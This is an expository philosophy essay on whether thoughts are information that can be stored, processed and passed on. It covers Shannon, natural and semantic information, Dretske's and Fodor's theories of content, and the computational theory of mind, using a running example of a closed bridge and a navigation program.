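# Whether thoughts are information that can be stored, processed and passed on, and what follows for machine minds

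## What a thought is, and what it would mean to call it information

Thinking includes considering, judging, recalling and working things out. The noun "thought" covers that activity and more, including opinions that someone holds for decades and rarely attends to. Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists and philosophers have often described all of this as information processing. Before the computer, many psychologists suspected that theories of memory and mental schemas were about nothing. Ulric Neisser, whose 1967 book gave cognitive psychology its name, answered them, "Information is what is transformed." Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*, include this in a longer history of how engineers' theories of communication, control and computation entered the study of the mind. People also talk about storing memories, processing bad news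 and sharing their thoughts. Whether any of these descriptions is literally true matters for machines. Computers certainly store and process information, and if a thought is nothing more than stored and processed information, it is hard to say what a computer lacks.

On her way home, Ana comes to a barrier across the road and thinks that the bridge is closed. She remembers it overnight. In the morning she writes "the bridge is closed" on a note, and later she tells Ben, who had planned to drive that way. A navigation program on Ben's phone stores the same fact because someone at the roads office has marked that stretch as shut, and the program plans routes around it. These may all be the same thought in different places, or they may be different things that we call by the same word.

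### Act, content, vehicle, attitude

Ana's thinking was an event in her head that took a moment at about six in the evening. Ben's thinking the next day was a separate event in his. Both are acts of thinking, though "act" here implies no effort or decision. What Ana thought, that the bridge is closed, can be true or false, and Ben can think it too. Philosophers call this the content, or the proposition, and it is not an event. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006).

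The German logician Gottlob Frege, in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, argues for distinguishing the process of thinking from what is thought. Nobody would call an eddy in a river true, because it is a process, and processes simply happen. The motion of atoms in a brain may be a thousand times livelier, but it is also a process, and calling it true would be just as absurd. So if something about Ana's thinking is true, it must be something other than the process. Frege called this the "thought", meaning the sense of a declarative sentence, and he expected the objection that other people use the word for a private mental act of thinking. Either usage is harmless as long as an argument doesn't switch from one to the other.

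Frege went further than the eddy argument supports, though. He held that contents exist independently of anyone's thinking and that thinkers merely grasp them. His Polish contemporary Kazimierz Twardowski drew a similar distinction but put the content inside the mind, where it lasts as long as the act does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski* explains his view with an arrow. The act is the pointing, the object is what the arrow points at, and the content is what makes the arrow point there and nowhere else. Two arrows can point at the same object, as "the Roman Juvavum" and "the birthplace of Mozart" both pick out Salzburg through different contents.

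That last point complicates the bridge example. Ana thinks of the bridge as the one by the mill, Ben perhaps thinks of it as the short way to work, and the program has a number for a road segment. All three concern the same physical structure, but they may not have the same content. The phrase "holds the same fact" obscures that possibility.

Another candidate for what a thought is comes from grammar. Twardowski (1979), in *Actions and products*, written before the First World War, paired verbs for actions with nouns for what those actions produce, such as "to race" with "the race" and "to think" with "the thought". Moltmann (2013), in *Propositions, Attitudinal Objects, and the Distinction between Actions and Products*, develops this into a theory. She observes that a claim can be true, while an act of claiming is neither true nor false, and that people can implement a decision but hardly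 an act of deciding. She concludes that Ana's thought is a product, as tied to Ana and to that evening as the act was, but capable of being true. In the usage that favours none of these theories, a content is just what someone thinks and someone else may think too.

A content needs something to carry it. Winning and Bechtel trace the term "vehicle" to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used it in 1969 for whatever makes a content present at a particular place and time, such as ink on a page or a pattern of electricity in a wire. In the example, the vehicles are some state of Ana's brain, the ink on her note, the sound waves between her and Ben, and a few stored digits on the phone. The philosopher Frances Egan (2013) defines vehicles as physical states or structures with causal powers, and contrasts them with the meaning they have. According to Mace and Roskies in *Vehicle realism, content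 pragmatism*, her 2025 book treats vehicles as real and content as a pragmatic matter, a combination they find uneasy.

Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warns against reading the properties of a vehicle into its content, or the reverse. Nobody would infer from the blue ink of Ana's note that the content of her message, that the bridge is closed, is also blue. But it is tempting to infer from a computer's keeping its records in separate pieces that what the records say must be divided in the same way, or that a mind with the same contents must be built like that.

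A thought also involves an attitude towards its content. Ana believes that the bridge is closed, Ben doubts it until he hears from her, and a ferryman downstream hopes it is true. These are different states of mind with the same content, and philosophers call them propositional attitudes. Frege similarly distinguished between thinking a thought, judging it true and asserting it to someone. Ana's note does not determine the attitude, since the same four words could open a short story. The digits on the phone do not determine it either. In the live map they steer Ben's car, while in a planner's trial run the same digits might only mean "suppose this bridge were closed".

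### Thoughts one is having and thoughts one still holds

People would ordinarily say that Ana still believes the bridge is closed while she is asleep. Her belief is then a standing, or dispositional, state. When she thinks of it again over breakfast, the state is occurrent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief illustrates the distinction with a runner. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is in bed, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" cannot.

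The distinction between occurrent and standing beliefs requires that Ana would think or act in certain ways if something prompted her. One familiar explanation of why she would is that a representation of the closed bridge stays in her memory all night and she retrieves it in the morning. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) state outright in *Belief*, an encyclopedia article on the cognitive science of belief, that the distinction presupposes storage. That seems too quick. Salt in a dry cupboard would dissolve if put in water, but no episode of dissolving is stored in its crystals. A good explanation of what Ana would do may be hard to find without a stored representation, but somebody has to argue for that explanation.

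If belief is strictly a disposition, then for Ana to believe something is for her to be inclined to act and react in certain ways. Oddly, her breakfast thought would then be a manifestation of the belief and could not be the belief, just as one run is not Corina's ability to run.

The word "thought" can refer to any of the things described so far. Ana's thought struck her at six (an act), it was true (a content), and it is on the kitchen table (a vehicle). Her thoughts about the council's repair schedule have not changed in years (standing attitudes). Anyone who claims that thoughts are information should therefore say which of these they mean.

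### Four claims in one sentence

Said without that care, "thoughts are information" packs together at least four claims:

1. The storage claim: memory stores thoughts.
2. The processing claim: thinking is the processing of what memory stores.
3. The discreteness claim: thoughts come as separate items, which one could in principle count.
4. The transfer claim: the contents of thoughts are objects that people can copy and pass on.

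They sound like one picture because for an ordinary computer file all of them hold together. For a mind they can come apart.

Thoughts could be stored without being stored as separate items. Some philosophers think that people represent the world less in sentences than in something like maps. If Ana has a mental map of the town and the bridge on it changes to closed, the same change puts the market further from her house and leaves the north bank with only one way out. With a list of sentences, she would have to infer each of these. The map stores something, but there is no obvious answer to how many thoughts it contains. However, people hold inconsistent beliefs, and a single map leaves little room for those. Another possible format is a network of connected units, with a number for the strength of each connection, and some theorists deny that this has anything like the structure of sentences.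 Grammar does favour separate items. Zaucha, in *Czy myśl jest wytworem*, finds that the Polish phrase for "a thought that" names something countable, and opinions and worries are countable in English too. But this is weak evidence about how a brain is organised.

The computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is computation over internal symbols, looks most plausible for occurrent thoughts, the ones a person is currently having, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* concedes. It is less plausible for standing beliefs, which a person holds even when not thinking about them. Ana believes that the bridge is closed to tractors, to ice cream vans and to anyone on horseback, but it is not credible that she had stored a separate symbol for each of these beliefs. Someone could therefore accept that Ana's reasoning is the processing of stored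 symbols and still deny that all her beliefs are stored.

Winning and Bechtel describe some communication as sending contents from one mind to another through a medium such as ink. Frege agrees that Ana and Ben can think the very same thing, but he holds that it was never in Ana's head, so it cannot be copied from her mind to Ben's. It is not in space, it does not change, and each of them grasps it separately. On Moltmann's account, Ana's thought and Ben's are two products that share a content by being exactly alike in that respect, much as two shirts can share a colour without one passing it to the other. Vehicles, by contrast, are uncontroversially copied. Photocopying Ana's note produces a second piece of paper without adding to the things she thinks.

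### If it holds for Ana, does it hold for the program?

On the simplest version of the storage claim, believing that the bridge is closed is just containing a representation with that content. By that test Ana believes it, but so do the navigation program and the kitchen note. To exclude things like the note, defenders of stored representations add that the representation must play a belief-like role. It must be available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief gives the example of a robot that stores a sentence about the chemical formula for water and retrieves it whenever the formula is relevant, which a note cannot do.

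The program is somewhere in between. It uses the closure in choosing routes, but it does not conclude that the bakery across the river will have a slow week, and it has no stake in whether anyone arrives. Does it have a belief, or part of one? Fred Dretske, a philosopher who explained representation by what an internal state has the function of indicating, discussed marine bacteria whose internal magnets guide them down towards water with little oxygen. On his account, the magnets represent a direction, but the bacteria have no beliefs, because belief requires a connected set of such systems, acquired partly by learning. He thought that exactly how much it requires was mostly a matter of terminology. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report that in the classic literature, thermostats and chess computers counted as believers only on a strongly dispositional view or in a borrowed sense.

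The processing claim has the same weakness when left unqualified. If any processing of stored items is thinking, the program thinks when it searches for a route, and a spreadsheet thinks when it doubles the figures in column A. People who defend the claim have a particular kind of processing in mind, so the claim depends on their account of it. If that account fits both Ana's reasoning and the route search, they should accept that the program thinks or explain what else Ana's case involves.

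Discreteness raises a different issue, because an engineer can find the program's record of the closure, delete it, and count the other records. If Ana's thoughts are also discrete items, one of them can be compared with that record. If they are not, she has no such item to compare, but this would show only that a thinking program's thoughts had a different format from hers.

If the transfer claim holds, the phone gets the same content from the roads office as Ben gets from Ana. Any difference between Ben and the phone would have to come afterwards, when Ben can wonder whether Ana misread the sign.

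To conclude that a program has thoughts because it stores information, one needs three more premises, and someone who accepts that it stores information can dispute all of them. The information must have content, which not everything called information does. The content must belong to the program, but a sceptic will say it belongs to the engineers who decided what the digits stand for. And the program must take some attitude to the content, or do something with it that amounts to thinking.

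The reverse argument is no better. If Ana's beliefs turned out not to be stored items at all, that would not rule out beliefs in machines, because the rival accounts do not depend on the inner mechanism. The belief entry describes an alien called Rudolfo who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. Many people would say that he has beliefs about tax deadlines before learning anything about what is inside him, and the same reasoning would apply to a machine with the same pattern of behaviour. Baron (2025), in *Are our thoughts ‘real’*, says that answering the older question of whether thoughts are physical would help with the question of machine thinking without completely settling it. The same applies to the question of whether thoughts are information.

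### What a language model is

Much of the current dispute concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are more complex than the navigation program. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts a huge collection of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Further training shapes how it answers, and after that the weights normally stay fixed. When a user types a question, the model combines its tokens with the weights to compute temporary numbers, called activations, and uses these to compute a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. Many recent models write out reasoning before the answer, and each token of that reasoning becomes part of the input for later tokens.

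In the bridge example, the vehicle for the closure could be the model's weights, if the training text mentioned the closure. It could also be a message Ben has just typed, the activations while the model processes his question, or reasoning it has already written out. *What the hell is a representation, anyway*, an essay for people who study the insides of AI models, offers the distinction between vehicle and content as the first tool for clarifying such research. The weights may turn out to match Ana's standing beliefs, the activations her occurrent thoughts and the written reasoning her note, but so far the only basis for this match is that the weights persist and the activations do not.

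## What "information" can mean: Shannon, natural and semantic information

The word "information" has at least three established meanings, and whether the information a program stores has content depends on which one is meant. Engineers use it for an amount, measured in bits. Many philosophers and neuroscientists use it for what one event indicates about another, as smoke indicates fire. In ordinary speech it usually means something a person could state, such as that the bridge is closed. Ana's note carries information in all three senses, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

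### Information as an amount

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) asked how a telegraph or telephone line can reproduce at one end a message selected at the other. He accepted that messages often have meaning, but wrote that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". A line has to work for any message a customer might choose, so the engineer needs to know the possible messages and how probable each one is, but not what they mean.

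If a message has probability p, its surprisal is log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose a bridge is closed one day in sixteen, and every morning the roads office sends out one word, "closed" or "open". "Closed" carries log₂(16) = 4 bits. "Open" carries only log₂(16/15), about 0.09 bits, because it is the expected message. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives 1/16 × 4 + 15/16 × 0.09, or about 0.34 bits a day. This average, Σ p log₂(1/p), is the entropy of the source. It would be 1 bit if the bridge were closed on half of all days, and zero if it never closed. Recording a year of bulletins at one binary digit a day takes 365 digits, but if closures fall at random, a good code needs only about 123 on average, or 0.34 a day.

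Now suppose that the bakery sells out of bread one day in sixteen. The message "sold out" then also carries 4 bits, as does a run of four heads from a fair coin, or a string of gibberish that a faulty machine prints with the same probability. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver warned readers of Shannon's theory that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry exactly the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Piccinini recalls in the blog post *An Information Taxonomy* that Fred Dretske compared the measure to the size of a bucket. The size limits how much the bucket can hold, but you have to look inside to find out what it holds.

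A reader of that post objected to calling surprisal "information". The uncertainty is 0.34 bits before the bulletin arrives and zero afterwards, whichever word it contains. On this view, both words transmit 0.34 bits, and the figures of 4 and 0.09 bits measure only how surprising each word is. The objection is reasonable, but neither measure distinguishes a message about a bridge from one about bread.

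Shannon also tested how closely probabilities alone could approximate English. He chose words at random according to how often each follows the one before, and got a string that included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", though nobody meant anything by it. A language model uses far richer statistics. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, so each token has a surprisal relative to that model, but this number doesn't show whether anything in the model has content.

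### What one event indicates about another

Barriers are correlated with closures, so Ana can learn from the barrier that the bridge is closed. Philosophers call this natural information. The rings in a tree stump carry natural information about the tree's age without anyone having agreed on a code.

In 1981, Dretske tried to define natural information using Shannon's probabilities. *Computation vs. information processing* (Piccinini and Scarantino, 2010) quotes his condition. A signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given the receiver's knowledge alone. The same signal can therefore settle a question for one person and leave it open for another. Suppose Ana knows that exactly one of the town's two bridges is shut. If she sees traffic crossing one, she learns that the other,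 by the mill, is shut. A stranger who didn't know that one bridge was shut would learn nothing about the mill bridge from the same sight.

Dretske wanted to use information to explain knowledge, and nobody can know that a bridge is closed when it is open. His definition likewise ensures that information is true, since whatever has probability 1 here has to be true. But the definition also mentions the receiver's knowledge, which already has content, so critics complained that he was using content to explain content. He replied that one could trace this knowledge back, step by step, to information that depended on no earlier knowledge. Scarantino says in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that, to his knowledge, nobody has worked this out in detail.

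Scarantino thinks a worse fault is that hardly any real signal meets the condition. If the bridge is closed on 10 of 160 days, and the barrier stands across the road on exactly those 10, the barrier raises the probability of a closure from 1/16 to 1, which meets Dretske's condition. But if workmen also forget to remove the barrier on 10 of the open days, it is up on 20 days and the bridge is closed on only half of them. On Dretske's definition, the barrier then no longer carries the information that the bridge is closed, even on the days when the bridge is closed. A second definition in the same book is even harder to meet, because it requires a law of nature connecting the signal to what it indicates, and no law of nature prevents workmen from leaving a barrier up by mistake.

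In *Information Without Truth*, Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) set a weaker condition. To carry natural information about something, a signal only has to make that thing more probable than it would be without the signal. The badly managed barrier meets this condition, since the probability of a closure is 1/2 when the barrier is up and zero when it isn't. Scarantino measures the change by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. This barrier gives log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/16), or 3 bits, and a perfectly managed one would give 4. He also distinguishes the size of the increase from the resulting probability. Three bits is a large increase, but when Ana sees the barrier up, there is still only an even chance that the bridge is closed.

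On this weaker account, a barrier that the workmen forgot to remove still carries natural information about a closure, even though the bridge is open. Scarantino and Piccinini say it carries the information that the bridge is *probably* closed, with a probability that may be modest. It would carry the information *that* the bridge is closed only if the bridge were closed. They want the weaker notion because animals rely on imperfect correlations, such as when they run from a sound that often, but not always, comes from a predator.

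### Information that someone could state

Ana's note, unlike the barrier, gets its meaning from convention. English speakers use its words to say that the bridge is closed, and the words would mean the same if she had misread the sign. If she were known for leaving such notes as jokes, this one would hardly change the probability that the bridge is closed, but readers could still understand it. Her muddy shoes carry natural information about her route home but no semantic information.

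The philosopher Paul Grice drew this contrast in 1957. "Those spots mean measles" is true only if the patient has measles, whereas three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even when it is nearly empty. Piccinini and Scarantino call the information in the three rings non-natural and equate it with representation. They call natural information semantic as well, but most disputes about "semantic information" concern the kind that someone could state. Non-natural information can come from conventions, and Piccinini and Scarantino suggest in *Computation and information* that it can also come from biological evolution, as in vervet monkeys, whose alarm calls stand for different predators although the monkeys never agreed on them. This matters for thoughts, because Ana needed no convention to think that the bridge was closed.

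Suppose the council reopens the bridge overnight, making Ana's note false. Philosophers disagree about whether the note is still information. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that semantic information has to be true. Dretske had said that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. According to Scarantino and Piccinini, Floridi supports his view with a test. A male policeman is male and a policeman, so the description splits in two. "A good policeman" doesn't split this way, because a good policeman may be a bad man. Floridi thinks that "false proposition" splits but "false information" does not. On his view, the claim that the earth has two moons is false, but it isn't also information about the earth's moons. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that this last judgement is what the argument was supposed to establish, and they don't share it.

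Floridi's other argument concerns a chemistry manuscript in which someone replaces every true sentence with its negation. He argues that information has surely been lost, yet if falsehoods count as information, the manuscript contains as much as before. Scarantino and Piccinini reply with a manuscript in which someone replaces the chemical truths with an equal amount of true biology. The total amount of information is unchanged, but a chemist would still say that the information was gone. So people who worry about losing information mostly care about *which* information they have, and one can explain the loss in Floridi's example without denying that falsehoods are information.

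Scarantino and Piccinini also point to how scientists talk. Psychologists study why people believe false information, and a computer processes wrong data the same way as right data. Some information is neither true nor false, such as the instruction to buckle up or a line of a program. Floridi can still reserve the word for truths, and Scarantino and Piccinini allow that a theory of knowledge may have good reason to do so. But that definition would be a poor choice for anyone who wants to say that thoughts are information. If Ana drives the long way round because she thinks the bridge is still closed when it has reopened, her thought guides her just as a true one would. It would be odd if the thought had stopped being the same sort of thing when the bridge reopened.

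### From natural information to belief

Natural information doesn't require a mind, so even a barrier or a tree stump can have it. Dretske hoped to explain beliefs in terms of natural information. Had he succeeded, his account would have explained how a physical system, including a machine, can have content without anyone assigning it. He began by treating the world as the sender of messages and the thinker as the receiver. *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind* traces the later steps of his account.

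Suppose a state of Ana's brain, B, occurs when she comes across closed bridges. B then carries information about closures, but also about everything on the way from the bridge to her brain, including the barrier and the light reflected from it. A belief isn't about all of that, so Dretske needed a way to pick out one item. He looked at which of these connections depend on others. Ana's experience carries information about the closure only because the barrier does, and the reverse doesn't hold, so her experience primarily represents the barrier.

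He then had to explain error, because natural information, as he defined it, cannot be false, and beliefs often are. In 1981 he answered that B gets its content while Ana is learning, when it becomes linked to closed bridges. Afterwards, something else can set B off without changing what it means. When a forgotten barrier sets it off, Ana has a false belief.

But why say that B means "the bridge is closed", when forgotten barriers cause B as well? Perhaps B means "the bridge is closed or someone has left a barrier up", in which case Ana has made no mistake. One could explain away every apparent error by adding its cause to the list of things that the state is about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem (in logic, a disjunction is an "or" statement). Appealing to a learning period doesn't remove the problem, because a forgotten barrier during the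 lessons would presumably have caused B too, so the lessons fit either meaning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the problem is slightly wider than false belief. If Ben asks Ana why she is walking, his question may make her think of the closed bridge. She has made no error, but a causal theory still has to explain why B isn't partly about questions.

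The weaker, probabilistic notion of natural information doesn't help. If B makes it more likely that the bridge is closed, the probability that the bridge is closed *or* someone left a barrier up is at least as high, since the longer description covers every case the shorter one covers. Isaac (2018) represents the content of a signal as a list of logarithms of probability ratios. Such a list may describe well what a barrier indicates, but Ana thinks one particular thing, and something has to select it from the list.

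There have been several attempts at a repair:

- **Normal conditions.** Only what causes B when conditions are normal counts towards its content, and forgotten barriers are abnormal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives several objections. Under normal conditions the pattern on Ana's retina causes B too, so B might be about that. B might also mean "closed, in normal conditions". And even if B does mean "closed" when all is normal, the theory has to say why it keeps that meaning on the abnormal days, which is when Ana makes her mistakes.
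- **Functions.** Dretske himself dropped the learning period and by 1988 held that B represents what it has the function of indicating. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood, and B could likewise fail at its job. He argued that facts about damage and disease don't depend on human interests, so the theory does not assume a mind in order to explain one. Some versions derive the function from natural selection, others from an individual's learning. But the problem returns as a question about the function, because a history in which B was useful to Ana may not settle whether its job was to indicate closed bridges or barriers across roads.
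- **Asymmetric dependence.** Fodor proposed that forgotten barriers cause B only because closed bridges do. If closed bridges stopped causing B, forgotten barriers would stop as well, but Ana could learn to spot forgotten barriers and still respond to real closures. This gives the right answer for the bridge. It is harder to say what makes the dependence run in that direction without assuming that B already means "closed".

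The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports no agreement that any repair works, and finds that attempts to separate the causes that fix content from other causes repeatedly risk assuming the meaning they are supposed to explain. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher recalls three colleagues with ties to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, saying that the failure of the whole project was accepted wisdom there. The philosopher disagreed and thought these theories had made important progress. Both judgements can be fair, because the repairs rule out some wrong answers but a complete theory would have to rule out all of them.

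Donald MacKay, a British physicist who wrote on information and the brain, defined information as whatever alters an agent's readiness to act towards its goals. After hearing about the bridge, Ben is ready to take the other road, even if he stays at home all day. On this view a message has meaning only for something with goals, so one cannot start with information and build the agent out of it, as Dretske hoped to do. The navigation program changes its routes when it receives news of the closure, but whether that news means anything to the program depends partly on whether reaching the destination is its own goal or only Ben's.

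### Why computing is not the same as processing information

People often use "computation" and "information processing" as synonyms. Piccinini and Scarantino trace the idea of computation to the mathematical logic of the 1930s and the idea of information to the communication and control engineering of the 1940s. Psychologists took up both ideas at about the same time and soon stopped distinguishing them.

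Digital computation is the manipulation of strings of digits according to a rule. A digit is any state that the machine can reliably distinguish from its other states, and it doesn't have to stand for a number or anything else. A computer can alphabetize a list of meaningless words as easily as a list of towns. The navigation program could run the same search steps on the same digits for a map of an imaginary country in a game, and nothing in it would carry information about a real road. Computation doesn't even require Shannon information. Most steps in a computer are deterministic, so the next digit has probability 1 given what came before and carries zero bits of information, since log₂(1) = 0.

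A device can also process information without digital computation. A dial thermometer's needle carries information about temperature by moving smoothly, without digits. Even a device that uses digits may do something other than compute with them. A converter in a music player, for example, turns them into a continuous electrical signal.

Piccinini and Scarantino define a broader "generic" computation, which covers any process whose function is to manipulate states by a rule that ignores what they are made of. All information processing is computation in that sense, and so is what neurons do with their electrical spikes. But they admit the notion is so broad that "the brain computes" follows almost trivially. It would be a discovery if the brain turned out to compute digitally, and evidence that it processes information cannot establish this. A system can also compute over states that represent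 nothing, so some critics are wrong to argue that the mind cannot be computing because it has no internal representations.

A language model certainly computes, since it runs on digital hardware. We still have to ask what natural information its activations carry and, separately, whether they have content in the way that Ana's thought does.

### "The brain processes information, and thoughts are information"

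People sometimes argue that the brain processes thoughts because it processes information and thoughts are information. This argument is invalid even if "information" has only one meaning. A bakery processes grain, and the seed in a farmer's barn is grain, but the bakery doesn't process that seed. The argument becomes valid if thoughts are said to be the very information that the brain processes, but it is then hard to find a meaning of "information" on which that claim is true and supported by the evidence.

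If "information" means Shannon information, the claim about the brain is sound. Neuroscientists calculate how many bits neurons' responses carry about a stimulus. But a thought isn't a number of bits. If it were, Ana's thought that the bridge is closed would be the same as a thought that the bakery has sold out, provided the two were equally probable.

If "information" means natural information, the claim about the brain is again well supported, because neural events correlate with events outside the brain. Thoughts still fit poorly. On Dretske's strict definition, no false thought could be information. The probabilistic definition allows false thoughts to be information, but what a thought indicates can differ from what it is about. Ana's thought that the bridge is closed makes it more likely that she came home by the river, but her thought isn't about her route. She can also think about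 a bridge that the council will never build, and her thought can't correlate with a bridge that never exists.

"Thoughts are information" becomes plausible only with semantic information, if "thought" means a content or a state that has one. But the claim about the brain is then much stronger, because it means that the brain works on internal states which represent things and can be wrong about them. Much of mainstream psychology assumes this, as Piccinini and Scarantino note, though some philosophers reject it, and a correlation between neurons and stimuli is not enough to prove it. Even if it is true, the brain still works on the vehicles rather than the contents. When Ana concludes that she must take the ferry, one state of her brain brings about another, while the content that the bridge is closed does not change. If "thought" means the act of thinking, it would be the processing itself,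 or a part of it, rather than what is processed.

The argument sounds convincing because its two premises rely on different senses of "information". The evidence for "the brain processes information" comes from amounts and correlations, while "thoughts are information" draws on the fact that people can state what they think. With "information" replaced by what it means in each case, the premises are that the brain processes signals that correlate with things in the world, and that thoughts have contents someone could state. Nothing follows from these premises about whether the brain processes thoughts. The same replacement blocks the argument about Ben's phone, which certainly processes digits that correlate with road closures. The conclusion could still be true in either case, and a theory on which thinking consists of operations on internal symbols would give an independent reason to believe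 it.

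## Thinking as computation over symbols

The classical computational theory of mind is the best-developed theory that treats thinking as an operation on internal symbols. Its defenders hold that reasoning and planning are literally computations, of broadly the kind a digital computer carries out, even though brains are made of cells. They need not hold that anyone could program a mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind*, computational theories remain among the most influential and most contentious approaches to the mind.

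The theory appeals partly because it addresses a puzzle older than computers. Ana's beliefs about the bridge support the conclusion that she should take the ferry, and they do so because of what they mean. But if her brain is a physical system, its states have physical causes, and it is hard to see how meaning could affect them. Supposing that some part of her brain understands the beliefs and acts on them doesn't solve the puzzle, because that part would need an interpreter inside it, and so on without end.

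### How a machine can respect meaning by reacting only to shape

In the nineteenth century, mathematicians discovered consistent geometries that contradict one of Euclid's postulates, which made them distrust the spatial intuition that many proofs had relied on. David Hilbert and others therefore rewrote proofs as strings of marks manipulated according to rules. The rules depend only on the shapes and arrangement of the marks (their syntax), not on what the marks mean (their semantics). Good rules lead from true sentences only to true sentences. In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine that could follow any such set of rules.

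As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Turing's machine has a tape divided into cells, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. A scanner sits over one cell at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it can write a symbol, erase one, or move one cell left or right. Its action depends only on its current state and the symbol in front of it. A table lists the operation and the next state for every combination.

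Ana reasons, "If the bridge is closed, take the ferry; the bridge is closed; so take the ferry." Advice is neither true nor false, so let F stand for "Ana should take the ferry". Let C stand for "the bridge is closed" and > for "if … then". The tape reads C > F / C, with a slash between the two premises and a blank cell at the end for the conclusion. A small machine for this inference would run like this:

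| Step | State | Symbol in the cell | Operation | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | C | move right | if-C |
| 2 | if-C | > | move right | if-C |
| 3 | if-C | F | move right | if-C-then-F |
| 4 | if-C-then-F | / | move right | if-C-then-F |
| 5 | if-C-then-F | C | move right | write-F |
| 6 | write-F | blank | write F | stop |

The names of the states only help the reader, and numbers would work as well. If the fifth cell had held a B, the scanner would have stopped there and left the last cell blank. With more rows in the table, the machine could treat any pair of premises of this form in the same way.

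None of the six steps depends on what C and F mean. If C meant "the cat is hungry" and F meant "Ana should feed the cat", the steps would be identical and still correct, because F is true whenever "if C then F" and C are both true. So a physical process can preserve truth even though it reacts only to shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a link in two stages, in which formal rules tie meaning to syntax and Turing's machine ties syntax to physical causes. This shows that reasoning *could* be a physical process, but according to the entry it is weak evidence that the theory is true.

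The link also depends on having the right table. A machine that wrote C when its premises were "if C then F" and F would run just as smoothly. It would write that the bridge is closed even when Ana should take the ferry only because her car has broken down. An engineer can rule out that table because she knows what > is supposed to mean, but no engineer set up Ana's brain. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, counts this among the problems that classical theorists never solved. He proposes that brains build their representations while learning to use them, with constant feedback from the body and its surroundings.

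### Fodor's inner sentences

Jerry Fodor applied the idea of a symbol-processing machine to ordinary beliefs and desires. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese. Its words combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they are arranged. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham had worked out a theory of mental language around 1323, but he had no account of a mechanism that could process it.

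According to Fodor's analysis, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Ana believes that the bridge is closed if and only if she stands in a particular relation to an inner sentence S that means that the bridge is closed. The relation depends on what her mind does with S. If S serves as a premise in her reasoning and combines with her desires to produce action, the relation is belief. Philosophers then say that S is in her "belief box", which is shorthand for this role and not a place in the brain. A ferryman who hopes the bridge is closed has a sentence with the same meaning in a different box.

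On this view, thinking is a causal sequence of such states. Two sentences in Ana's belief box, "if the bridge is closed, I should take the ferry" and "the bridge is closed", cause a third, "I should take the ferry". The third sentence and her desire to get across together cause her to go to the landing stage.

Ana can believe that the bridge is closed to ice cream vans without having stored that belief. To allow for such beliefs, Fodor restricted his analysis to what he called core cases, in which the attitude plays a causal part in a mental process. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Ana needs a mental sentence about ice cream vans only when the question arises and she makes a judgement about it.

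Daniel Dennett raised a different objection, using the example of a chess program that the designer of a rival program had described as thinking "it should get its queen out early". This description helped predict the program's moves, yet nothing in the program had that content. Fodor replied by distinguishing representations from the rules for handling them. The program represents positions on the board, and its early queen moves result from how it handles those representations. In the same way, the rule for "if … then" appears nowhere on the tape in the machine above. This distinction lets Fodor keep the theory, but he has to admit that some useful descriptions of what a system thinks don't correspond to any inner sentence.

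Fodor accepts the processing part of "thoughts are information" for the reasoning his theory covers, and he specifies the kind of processing. He needs the storage claim for beliefs that Ana acquires and later uses, because in the classical version of his theory inner sentences stay in memory until a process uses them. He doesn't need it for everything she could be said to believe. He accepts the discreteness claim in full, since each inner sentence is a separate item made of separate words, and someone could in principle count the sentences in Ana's belief box at a given moment.

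The transfer claim doesn't follow. When Ana tells Ben about the bridge, Ben forms his own inner sentence, and nothing has to leave Ana's head. Fodor believed in propositions that both sentences could express, but the philosopher Hartry Field accepts mental representations with meanings without positing propositions. Even where the storage claim holds, Ana stores an inner sentence, and her belief is her relation to that sentence.

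One worry about this account is that meaning seems to play no causal role. Ana walks to the landing stage and not to the post office because her intention is about the ferry, yet the machine would have gone through the same steps whatever F meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers find Fodor's answers to this problematic. Some of them hold that computation can be sensitive to meaning. They compare meaning to the momentum of a baseball, which helps to break a window even though the window doesn't represent it.

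### Productivity

Fodor had no way to look for inner sentences directly. He argued that they best explain certain abilities, and the argument from productivity can be set out in four premises:

1. There is no limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have. Ana can think that Ben's neighbour has a boat, that Ben's neighbour's neighbour has a boat, and so on.
2. Her brain is finite.
3. A finite stock of inner words explains how a finite brain could have this ability, if the rules for combining words also apply to the results of earlier combinations.
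4. No other explanation does as well.

The argument concludes that Ana probably thinks in such a language.

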